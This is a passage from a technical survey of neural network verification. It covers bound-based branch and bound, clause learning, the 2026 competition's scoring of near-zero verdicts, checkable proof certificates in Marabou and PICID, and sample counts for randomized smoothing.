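Wang and colleagues report that, on a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems, their method ran up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming. Some of that speedup comes from the graphics processor, which linear programming solvers could not use. They also report that their method, stopped early, verified more images than the semidefinite solver of Dathathri and colleagues in about a thousandth of the time. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter on the undivided problem, but splitting the problem and using bounds that are quick to compute made better use of computing time.

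More recent versions reuse what the search learns. Suppose the tool has discarded a part in which unit 1 is active, meaning that it passes its input through, and unit 2 outputs zero. Let r1 and r2 be 1 for an active unit and 0 otherwise. The inequality

r1 − r2 ≤ 0

rules out this combination and no other, and the tool can add it as a cutting plane to every other part. The relaxation allows r1 and r2 to be fractions, and the inequality excludes some of those as well, such as r1 = 0.9 with r2 = 0.2. It can therefore tighten a bound before the search has split on either unit.

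The 2025 version added Clip-and-Verify, which uses bounds to cut away the regions of a part where no counterexample can exist. The developers say in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on stability proofs for controllers.

### Clause learning beside it

NeuralSAT treats its search as a satisfiability problem. A SAT solver chooses the phases of unstable ReLUs, and a second component checks whether a counterexample is still possible under those choices. If not, NeuralSAT records a clause that forbids that combination of phases, much as Planet did in 2017. For the combination above, the clause would be "unit 1 outputs zero or unit 2 is active". Once the search has fixed the phase of one of these units, the clause can force the phase of the other.

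NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN are more similar than this suggests. NeuralSAT's check rules out a branch by using an over-approximation of the network to bound the values it can produce there. α,β-CROWN's cutting plane expresses the same fact as NeuralSAT's clause.

Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, measured the effect of additional logical reasoning on each kind of tool. Before the search, their procedure fixes each unstable ReLU in each phase in turn and quickly recomputes the bounds. Sometimes the bounds show that a phase is impossible, or that it forces the phase of another unit. The procedure stores these facts, and a SAT solver checks them at every part, which often takes far less computation than a bound. The procedure also uses them to shorten learned clauses and cutting planes, because shorter ones rule out more of the search.

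They added this to α,β-CROWN and to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Both tools already learned from discarded parts, so the table shows only the effect of the extra reasoning.

| Tool | Benchmark | Proved to hold, before | Proved to hold, after | Timeouts, before | Timeouts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
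| Marabou | safeNLP | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR, smaller network, adversarial training | 91 | 92 | 9 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR, smaller network, mixed training | 88 | 90 | 18 | 16 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR, larger network, adversarial training | 95 | 97 | 35 | 33 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

The gains are large for Marabou and small for α,β-CROWN. On the larger CIFAR network, α,β-CROWN's average number of parts fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but its average proof time only fell from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds, probably because it bounds parts in large batches, so each part it avoids would have taken very little time. Marabou runs on ordinary processor cores and saves much more time for each part it avoids.

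Logical reasoning did not help find counterexamples. On safeNLP, Marabou found 21 fewer than before, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search order. α,β-CROWN found all its counterexamples with the initial attack, before any splitting.

### What the size of a bound is good for

Only the sign of a bound matters for discarding a part, but its size helps determine how the tool handles the parts it cannot discard yet.

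One such decision is where to split. Filtered smart branching, a rule that α,β-CROWN can use, takes a few promising ReLUs, computes the bounds after splitting on each, and picks the one with the largest improvement. The sign of the bound alone would be useless for choosing between the candidates, since all of them usually leave the bound above zero.

A verifier must also choose which part to examine first. A part whose bound is far above zero has more room for a counterexample than one whose bound is just above zero. Oliva, a tool designed to find counterexamples quickly, starts with the parts that seem most likely to contain one. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems. Oliva found more counterexamples (44 against 7) but proved fewer properties (284 against 364).

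The main experiment of Ren and colleagues tests more directly how useful a bound's sign is compared with its size. Each step along a path through the search adds a split, and the bound usually improves with each split until it reaches zero and the tool can discard the part. An ordinary verifier computes the bound after every split. Ren and colleagues skip most of these computations, in two ways.

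The method that uses only the sign makes 1, 2, 4 and then 8 splits at once, until the bound is no longer above zero. It then narrows down the exact point by repeated halving. The method that uses the size predicts the point instead. If the bound was b₀ at the start and is b after t splits, a straight line through the two values reaches zero after

t · b₀ / (b₀ − b)

splits. If the bound has fallen from 3 to 2 after four splits, for example, the method tries twelve next. It corrects the prediction with each new bound and finishes with the same halving. Finding the exact point is worthwhile because the tool still has to check the opposite phase of every ReLU it split on, and unnecessary splits would add to that work.

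Both methods assume that the bound improves steadily. With α,β-CROWN, the bound sometimes gets worse after a split because the tool searches for new slopes each time. Ren and colleagues found that this happened in 0.1% to 3.4% of splits, depending on the network. A worse bound can slow the search but cannot invalidate a proof.

The sign-only method reduced the average running time by about 4% compared with α,β-CROWN. The size-based method reduced it by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, and by up to 44.7% on a single problem. It also proved 373 properties, against 364 for α,β-CROWN and 366 for the sign-only method. The benefit came from long paths. In one problem, the size-based method needed an average of 6.3 bounds on paths of 16 to 40 splits, against 11.2 for the sign-only method. On paths of up to seven splits, it needed 7.1, against 5.6. In the worst case, a bad prediction made the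 size-based method 16.7% slower than α,β-CROWN.

This is good evidence that the size of a bound carries useful information, but the experiment ran on eight CPU cores without a GPU. α,β-CROWN normally bounds many parts at once on a GPU, where skipping some of them might save much less. Ren and colleagues leave that for future work.

A bound can also help predict that a run will time out. Such a run uses its whole time limit without reaching a verdict, and on hard benchmarks these runs account for most of the computation. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a classifier to recognise them. Every ten seconds, the classifier estimates whether the run will finish within its 600-second limit, and stops it if it predicts a timeout with at least 99% confidence.

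The classifier uses the bound before splitting, the current bound, and the smallest margin an attack achieved. It also uses features unrelated to bounds, such as the number of unstable ReLUs, the depth of the search, and the share of parts already settled.

Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs of three verifiers, and it cut running time by 64% on average. For α,β-CROWN, total graphics-processor time over 11 benchmarks fell from about 326 hours to 71, but the tool no longer solved 17 of the 5,785 instances it had solved before. The method did worst where it had few examples to learn from, and ten of the 17 unsolved instances came from one benchmark on which α,β-CROWN almost never timed out.

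The bounds are only some of the classifier's features, so we can't credit them with the whole saving. The classifier also learned from other runs on the same benchmark, which had to use their full time limit first. That extra computation may be worthwhile for someone who wants a network's verified accuracy over thousands of images. Early stopping would gain nothing in the competition, because giving up after ten seconds scores the same as timing out.

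### Verdicts near zero

Because rounding can change the sign of a violation close to zero, the 2026 competition sorted counterexamples into three groups. The organisers ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and ignored the output reported by the verification tool.

- If the input and the computed output both met the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct. It earned 10 points, and any tool that had answered "holds" lost 150.
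- If the input met its constraints exactly but the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned 10 points. The counterexample did not count against anyone else.
- Any other counterexample was wrong and cost the tool 150 points.

Under the middle group, two opposite verdicts on one instance can both earn full points, and this seems to have happened. On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control instances, α,β-CROWN returned "holds" 34 times and "violated" 16 times. Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned "violated" 17 times, so each contradicted α,β-CROWN at least once. None of the three was penalised, which is possible under the rules only if the disputed counterexamples fell within the tolerance.

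Without the middle group, a tool could lose 150 points for adding the same numbers in a different order from ONNX Runtime. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference calculation also rounds, so a borderline counterexample could change groups with another version of the software. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

Proofs have the same problem, since α,β-CROWN computes some of its bounds with 32-bit numbers. Rounding may explain the sign of a bound of −0.00001, but almost certainly not that of a bound of −1 on outputs of ordinary size. The size of the bound therefore gives some indication of how far to trust the verdict, but the competition does not require tools to report it.

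### What the ranking can settle

The ranking cannot show whether optimising bounds beats searching for a yes-or-no answer, because no leading tool does only one of them. Marabou, which comes closest to the original Reluplex approach, did not enter. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run on a graphics processor, but this does not show how much each of these contributes.

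The order of third and fourth place had little to do with method. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the safeNLP questions correctly, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score there to zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, its total would have been about 1,814.7, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6. At least 58 of the mistakes were on false properties, judging by the answers of the two tools that solved the whole benchmark. NeuralSAT either declared those properties true or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the published totals do not distinguish the two. A fault in writing out counterexamples can ruin a tool's score, as it did for Agate, a new tool that finished last with 955 wrong answers.

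Year-to-year changes in rank are also hard to interpret. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, but both competition reports list the same version of its code. PyRAT came third in both years, although it ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and a machine with one in 2026.

The choice of problems also affects the results. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including the drone controller on which PyRAT solved 8 instances and NeuralSAT none. A different team chose the certified-training problems based on how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them. Neither practice is improper, and choosing problems that are hard for the best tool may even put it at a disadvantage. But teams also tune their tools to the benchmarks, while NeuralSAT's developers say theirs runs without tuning.

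Bright, a young tool that came seventh, shows how much engineering can matter. It uses the same propagation methods as α,β-CROWN, including the α slopes and β multipliers, and ran on the same type of machine, but it solved 122 instances on CIFAR-100 while α,β-CROWN solved 160. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses, solved 137, so the gap between the two tools with the same bounding methods was larger than the gap between either of them and NeuralSAT. Bright's overall place was low mainly because it handles only a few types of network. It averaged about 91 points out of 100 on the 11 benchmarks it entered.

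## Proofs that a second program can check

Requiring the tools in the 2026 competition to report their bounds would not have shown which "holds" verdicts were proofs and which were guesses. If a verifier prints a bound of −0.3, the same program computed both the bound and the verdict, so anyone who suspects a bug or a rounding error has as much reason to doubt the bound as the verdict.

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, and Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to prove a mature one correct. Developers of SAT and SMT solvers faced the same problem earlier. Their solution was to have the solver write out a proof certificate that a separate, much simpler program checks, so users only have to trust the checker.

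### Farkas' lemma

For linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma describes what the certificate has to contain. Write the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists the unknowns. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some v satisfies all the inequalities.
- There are non-negative multipliers λ, one per inequality, with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

In the second case, multiplying each inequality by its λ and adding them up cancels every unknown. This would make zero less than or equal to a negative number, so the inequalities cannot all hold.

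The first section's network has output y = −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), and the property is y ≥ −5. Call the outputs of the two ReLUs a1 and a2. The upper lines of the triangles and the condition for a violation are

a1 − s/2 ≤ 2, a2 + s/2 ≤ 2 and −a1 − a2 ≤ −5.

Adding all three, each with multiplier 1, gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no counterexample exists. A reader can confirm this without knowing how the solver found the multipliers.

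The −1 is also the relaxation's best upper bound on the violation. Looser bounds also give certificates, as long as they are negative. With the first section's weights, t on each triangle line and 1 − t on each constant limit, the sum becomes 0 ≤ 3 − 4t, which is a contradiction for every t above 3/4. At t = 3/4 the sum is 0 ≤ 0, which proves nothing because the third inequality also allows the harmless case a1 + a2 = 5.

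### How Marabou builds a proof tree

In 2022, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* added proof certificates to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou stores the network's weighted sums as equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper limit. Its version of a Farkas certificate is a vector w with one multiplier per equation, which can be positive or negative. Adding up the equations with these multipliers leaves a single equation,

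Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0.

The checker then computes the largest value the left-hand side could have, using the upper limit of xᵢ where cᵢ is positive and the lower limit where cᵢ is negative. If this value is below zero, the equation has no solution within the limits.

These equations don't include the triangle inequalities, so the small example needs a split. Let z1 and z2 be the inputs of the two ReLUs, so that z1 + z2 = 0, and suppose Marabou already has bounds of 0 and 4 on each of their outputs, a1 and a2. The output equation is y + a1 + a2 = 0, and a counterexample would need y ≤ −5. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases.

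- If z1 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0. The left-hand side is at most −5 + 0 + 4 = −1, a contradiction.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then z2 ≤ 0, so a2 = 0. The left-hand side is at most −5 + 4 + 0 = −1, again a contradiction.

The proof is a tree with the split at its root and one vector at each of its two leaves. The second leaf also needs a lemma, because the step from z2 ≤ 0 to a2 = 0 depends on the ReLU function and can't be derived by combining equations. Marabou stores the lemma as a vector that proves z2 ≤ 0, together with the name of the ReLU rule that gives a2 = 0.

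A real run can tighten limits many thousands of times, often without affecting the final contradiction. To save memory, Marabou keeps two vectors per variable, one for the current lower limit and one for the upper, instead of storing a separate proof for each tightening that follows from the equations alone. It updates a vector when the corresponding limit improves. If the new limit depends on other improved limits, Marabou adds in their vectors, so it can later discard the intermediate steps. A branch ends when some variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, and the difference between the two vectors is the proof for that leaf.

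The checker then does four things.

1. It confirms that the root of the tree matches the question the user asked.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, and updates the limits.
3. It checks each lemma's vector and confirms that the rule is on a list fixed in advance.
4. At each leaf, it adds up the equations and confirms that the largest possible value is negative.

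None of this requires a linear programming solver or even division, which makes the arithmetic more stable. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a version that builds the tree during the search and runs the checker automatically when the property holds, but that version supports proofs for only some of Marabou's features.

### The first experiments

The 2022 experiments tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Marabou found that the property holds in 113 of the 180 cases. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the verification itself. The authors had turned off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably leaves out the time those parts would have saved.

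The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and 77 of them failed the check. The failures affected 16 of the 113 properties, most of which had only a handful of bad leaves. cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, then checked the 77 leaves in less than 20 seconds each and confirmed that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's verdicts on these leaves were therefore right even though its proofs were wrong. This suggests using Marabou to verify the whole network and cvc5 to repair the few leaves that fail, since cvc5 is far too slow to verify a whole aircraft network.

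Marabou simplifies the network and the property before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate doesn't cover mistakes made during that simplification.

### Making the proofs smaller

The larger problem was memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* repeated the experiment in 2025 with a 16 GB memory limit, and the existing method exceeded it on 57 of the 180 aircraft properties. An average proof contained about 300,000 vectors, counting leaves and lemmas.

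Most of the lemmas turned out to be unnecessary. Each time Marabou closes a leaf, the new method uses the equation Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0 to find which limits the contradiction depends on. It keeps the lemmas that supplied those limits, then examines their proofs in the same way. It can delete every other lemma once the search has finished with that part of the tree. This step alone removed 80% of the vectors on the aircraft networks, and no property ran out of memory.

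A further step uses the size of the contradiction. Suppose the largest value at a leaf is −2, and would be −1 if one variable still had its original, looser limit. Either value is a contradiction, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma that tightened that limit. The method starts with the lemmas that contribute least and removes as many as it can while the total stays negative. (As printed, the algorithm's test also lets the total reach exactly zero, which would no longer be a contradiction at a leaf.)

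The table gives averages with both steps, over the problems that every version solved.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Verification before (s) | Verification after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 266 | 295 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | 87 | 93 |
| MNIST classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | 1,278 | 1,583 |
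| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 61 | 60 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

On the MNIST classifier, which has seven layers of 250 ReLUs, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. The minimised proofs took a sixth of the time to check, which saved more time than the slower verification added.

Minimisation can remove lemmas from a proof but not leaves from the search tree, because every part of the search still needs its own contradiction. Making the tree smaller requires a better search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

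### Learning from the proofs

A proof can also improve the search that produces it. Suppose Marabou has fixed the phases of eight ReLUs before it reaches a contradiction, but the minimised proof uses only three of those phases. A SAT solver can then learn a clause that rules out that combination of three.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built PICID, a verifier based on this idea, by joining Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. Earlier tools such as Planet also looked for short clauses but had to run a solver again to find them, whereas PICID reads its clauses from proofs it needs anyway. It writes the complete proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent checker, Carcara, then verifies the proof with arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

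The table compares the tools on the 180 aircraft properties. The times are averages over the true properties that all the tools solved.

| Tool | Properties proved | Verification (s) | Checking (s) | Proofs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, writing Alethe proofs | 82 | 522 | 395 | 82 |
| PICID | 95 | 226 | 114 | 94 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 110 | 128 | 288 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 49 | 731 | 58 |

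Across four benchmarks, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on true properties as Marabou writing Alethe proofs. Writing proofs in this format slows Marabou down, and PICID was 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast when Marabou used its own format. Results on false properties were mixed, and PICID was slower on one benchmark.

NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the 2026 competition, proved more properties and was faster. But it produced no proof for 55 of its 135 verdicts, and the checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. Its proofs leave out much of the detail, so the checker has to call a mixed-integer solver repeatedly to fill the gaps. That solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same kinds of errors as the verifier.

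More than 99% of PICID's own proofs passed, but there was a cluster of failures on the safety certificates for controllers. PICID declared eight of these properties true, and only five of the proofs were fully valid. Carcara rejected two of the other three, and the third contained a hole, a step that PICID marks as unproved when a vector fails PICID's internal test. In one instance on this benchmark, PICID declared a property true for which Marabou had found a counterexample. The verdict alone would have given a user no warning, but holes in the proof marked the parts of the search where the error could lie.

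### How rounding produces a false proof

Changing the example's property slightly, to y ≥ −3.9999999, shows how such errors arise. This property is false because y = −4 at the input (2, 2), a worst-case violation of 0.0000001. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the threshold to −4, so the computed bound on the violation is 0, and a verifier that accepts bounds of zero declares the property true. On a real network, each bound adds up thousands of rounded products, and the errors can also push a slightly positive bound below zero. Using 64-bit numbers makes these errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

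With exact fractions, the same inequalities add up to 0 ≤ 0.0000001. This is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects the proof. The verifier can still use fast, inexact arithmetic during the search, because only the final check has to be exact. Exact arithmetic is practical there because the check consists of multiplying, adding and comparing.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes a format for certificates made of fractions. One type is the Farkas certificate above. The other proves a bound directly. To show that cᵀv ≤ τ follows from Av ≤ b, it supplies non-negative multipliers λ with

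λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ τ.

In the two-ReLU example, this type of certificate proves a1 + a2 ≤ 5 with t = 3/4. The Farkas certificate could not prove this borderline bound.

Gokavarapu also proves that if a system of inequalities with d unknowns has no solution, some Farkas certificate uses at most d + 1 of them. An aircraft network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLUs, each with two variables, has 610 unknowns, so the certificate for each leaf would need at most 611 inequalities. This limits the size of each leaf's certificate but not the number of leaves, which is the more serious problem.

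A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), designs a verifier around these certificates. The verifier works mainly with a linear relaxation. If the relaxation returns a point that is inconsistent with the ReLU function at some unit, the verifier makes that unit exact and tries again. It also merges results from the two halves of a split region. If the violation is at most β₁ in one half and at most β₂ in the other, it is at most max(β₁, β₂) in the whole region, and the verifier can reuse this bound there as a lemma.

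Neither proposal has been tested. The papers contain proofs and small examples worked by hand, and the second also includes a plan for experiments but no software. A trial run could have caught an error in the second paper's main algorithm, which, as printed, returns "unknown" even after it has settled every part of the problem. The mathematics of the certificates is standard and sound, but the papers give no evidence about how large the proofs would be or how long the fractions would grow on a real network.

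A safety margin is an alternative to exact arithmetic. If rounding can change a computed bound by at most δ, then any result at or below −δ is a valid proof. δ must be a proven limit on the rounding error, because a tolerance that only looks small guarantees nothing. Gokavarapu's examples use a margin in the opposite direction. To avoid strict inequalities, one example replaces the question "can y exceed 1?" with "can y reach 1.1?". A "no" to the second question doesn't rule out values between 1 and 1.1, so it proves a weaker property.

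### Whether a better bound gives a better proof

Optimising a bound past zero makes the proof at each leaf more tolerant of numerical error. In the two-ReLU example, t = 1 gives a sum of −1, so the proof remains valid for any error smaller than 1. A certificate with t just above 3/4 is equally valid in exact arithmetic, but a tiny rounding error could make it fail.

This matters even with an exact checker, because the multipliers usually come from a solver that rounds. Marabou's format tolerates small rounding errors because any vector w gives a valid equation. A small error in w changes the largest value only slightly, so the leaf still passes if that value was far enough below zero. Gokavarapu's format requires the unknowns to cancel exactly, which rounded multipliers will rarely achieve. When PICID translates Marabou's vectors into Alethe, it solves this problem by computing in arbitrary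 precision which multiples of the variables' limits are needed to cancel the terms left over from the equations.

Better bounds can also make a proof shorter. In the two-ReLU example, the triangle inequalities reduce the proof from a split, two leaves and a lemma to a single contradiction. The minimisation experiments give a rough idea of how much larger contradictions help. After the unused lemmas were gone, exploiting contradictions that were larger than necessary removed a further 11% of the vectors on the aircraft networks and about 40% on the MNIST classifier and safeNLP. But this uses up the slack that protects a leaf from rounding, so a minimised proof is more vulnerable to rounding errors.

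It is still unclear whether extra optimisation is worth the computation it takes. The minimisation method takes each vector as given, and its developers leave the search for better vectors to future work. Researchers could test this by running the same verifier with different amounts of optimisation and comparing proof lengths, but none of these papers reports such an experiment.

The tools with the best bounds don't yet produce such proofs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) compare tools in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* and credit Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, with proof certificates. In principle, α,β-CROWN's dual variables already supply the multipliers, but the triangles rely on limits for every hidden unit, and a full proof would have to justify those limits too. Isac and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for leaving such methods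 out of PICID, and acknowledge that PICID therefore handles smaller networks than the leading tools.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Even when every step passes, the checker itself may contain an error. Marabou's original checker reduces the amount of code a user has to trust, but it is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so rounding errors are still possible. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a system in which the same code can be both run and proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) completes the work with formal proofs that the checker's tests for contradictions are valid.

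This assurance makes checking slower. Isac and colleagues note that the Imandra checker also lacks support for basic optimisations that verifiers rely on, which restricts it to small networks. Carcara is a compromise. Nobody has formally verified it, but it is mature and much smaller than PICID, and it uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

Even an exactly checked proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't specify the order of additions, which affects the rounding, and that the software running the network may choose different algorithms on different hardware. They cite Jia and Rinard, who found floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had proved over the real numbers. A margin can help here too. If the deployed output provably never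 differs from the ideal one by more than δ, a proof that the ideal network's violation is at most −δ also shows that the deployed network satisfies the property.

The property can also be the wrong one. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car whose neural network controls its distance from the car in front. A verifier can prove that the network always brakes hard enough under certain conditions. But the passengers need the cars never to collide, and proving that requires a second proof about how the cars move.

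Translation between the two levels can introduce mistakes. The network may receive speeds and distances rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the property has to use the same scale. Some inputs have no natural numerical form. If a sensor reports only yes or no, a programmer may encode the answers as 1 and 0. Cordeiro and colleagues report that users commonly let the verifier consider every value from 0 to 1, because treating the two values separately takes much more computation. A proof over the whole interval is still valid for both answers, but the verifier may instead return a counterexample at 0.97, which the sensor can never produce.

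## Randomized smoothing: testing one radius or estimating the largest

Every verifier described so far analyses a network's weights, which becomes harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. If one class wins by a large enough margin, small changes to the input provably cannot alter the result, whatever the network's internal structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, where no other certified method had yet proved feasible.

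Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large network, so the program estimates them by sampling. It needs far more samples to estimate the largest safe change than to test whether a given size of change is safe.

### From votes to a radius

Call the network the base classifier. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose on a noisy copy. Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above 1/2, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with Euclidean length below

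R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Changing the input by some amount shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The shift does most damage when a flat boundary separates the copies that vote for the winning class from the rest, and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. Even then, a change of length r leaves the winning class with a share of at least

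Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

If the violation is defined as 1/2 minus this class's share, the formula gives an upper bound on the violation, and this bound is negative when r < R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p alone.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.841, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1 and the radius is 0.5. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of this length could alter one pixel by half its range or a thousand pixels by about 4/255 each.

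### The usual procedure

The program first classifies 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winning class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies, counts the votes for that class and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard lower confidence bound for a probability. With the usual error rate, α = 0.001, the bound exceeds the true p in at most one run in a thousand. If the bound is above 1/2, the program puts it into the formula for R; otherwise it abstains. This took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising images), still uses the same kind of procedure, with a sample size fixed in advance.

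Even 100,000 unanimous votes can't prove that p = 1. When all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which limits the certified radius here to about 3.8σ. Curves of certified accuracy against radius therefore drop suddenly to zero at that limit.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary, especially when p is close to 1. His replacement uses an extra random number to make the error rate exactly α, and he proves that no valid interval is less conservative. But two people with identical vote counts can report different radii.

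### Asking about one radius

Suppose a user with σ = 0.5 only wants to know whether radius 0.5 is safe. The program then has to show that p is at least 0.841. If p were lower, the probability that the network assigns all 40 noisy copies to the guessed class would be below 0.841⁴⁰, which is just under 0.001. So 40 unanimous results are enough to certify the radius at that error level, provided that the class was guessed and the sample size fixed at 40 before the copies were drawn.

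A test this small often misses robust images. If p = 0.95, the radius is really 0.82, but all 40 votes agree only 13% of the time. A larger test could allow some dissenting votes, but the best size depends on p, which is unknown.

Voráček therefore distinguishes the rate α of wrongly declaring an input robust at the chosen radius from the rate β of wrongly declaring it not robust. The usual procedure fixes α and the number of samples, which can make β needlessly small. For example, with 1,000 samples, the chance of error in telling a true probability of 0.5 from a threshold of 0.4 is about two in a billion. Voráček instead fixes both error rates and stops sampling once there is enough evidence.

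### Checking after every sample

Stopping early is unsafe with an ordinary confidence bound. Suppose p is just below 0.841, so the right answer is "no". The program returns "yes" if the first 40 votes are unanimous. Otherwise it draws 14 more votes and returns "yes" if at most one of the 54 is against. Each test alone has an error rate just under 0.001, but the chance of a false "yes" from at least one of them is about 0.0017. More checks raise it further, and with no limit on their number, an ordinary bound will eventually exceed the true p.

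A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every sample, and the probability that all the intervals contain p is at least 1 − α. The program can stop at any time, or continue later, without increasing the error rate. Voráček gives two ways to build one.

The union-bound method divides α among a series of checks. In its simplest form, it updates the interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allows the k-th check an error of α/(k(k + 1)). These allowances add up to α. After t samples, the width of the interval is at most proportional to

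√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t).

Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Checking after every sample would leave less of α for each check, which would replace log log t with the larger log t.

The betting method tests each candidate value of p with an imaginary game. The player starts with 1 unit of money and, before each sample, divides all of it between "the next copy votes for the class" and "it does not". After h votes for the class in t samples, the player stakes a fraction (h + 1/2)/(t + 1) on another vote for the class. A correct bet pays 1/p times the stake on the first outcome and 1/(1 − p) times the stake on the second. If the candidate is the true value, the game is fair, and the chance that the player's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method therefore rules out a candidate once the money reaches 1/α.

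For the threshold 0.841, the player loses money on the first three unanimous votes, because the stakes are too low, and gains from the fourth onwards. After 55 votes the money passes 1,000 and the test can stop. The union-bound method with doubling needs 64 votes. So when the votes are unanimous, being able to stop at any time adds 15 to 24 samples to the original 40.

### How many samples this saves

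Voráček compared both methods with an earlier one by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100 samples, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, and uses a quarter of α at each stage. The table gives the average number of samples per CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 1. The second network is a retrained copy of the first.

| Network | Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
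| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting used 25 to 190 times fewer samples than the usual 100,000. Its advantage over Horváth and colleagues' method was much smaller and depended on the network. At radius 0.5, the advantage was 3.7-fold on the first network and less than twofold after retraining. For changes measured by the sum of the pixel differences, the savings at larger radii were mostly modest, and sometimes betting saved no time.

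On the first network, estimating p took many more samples than testing one radius. The betting method needed 20,918 samples on average to narrow p down to an interval of width 0.03 and 199,771 for a width of 0.01, while deciding whether radius 0.5 was safe took 531.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), who did not develop the betting method, found a smaller but still substantial gain in running time. The betting method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and standard smoothing took 9.8. On ImageNet, the times were 24.9 and 123.5 seconds. For networks trained on noisy images, the certified accuracies of the two methods differed by less than one percentage point at every radius.

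### When p is close to the threshold

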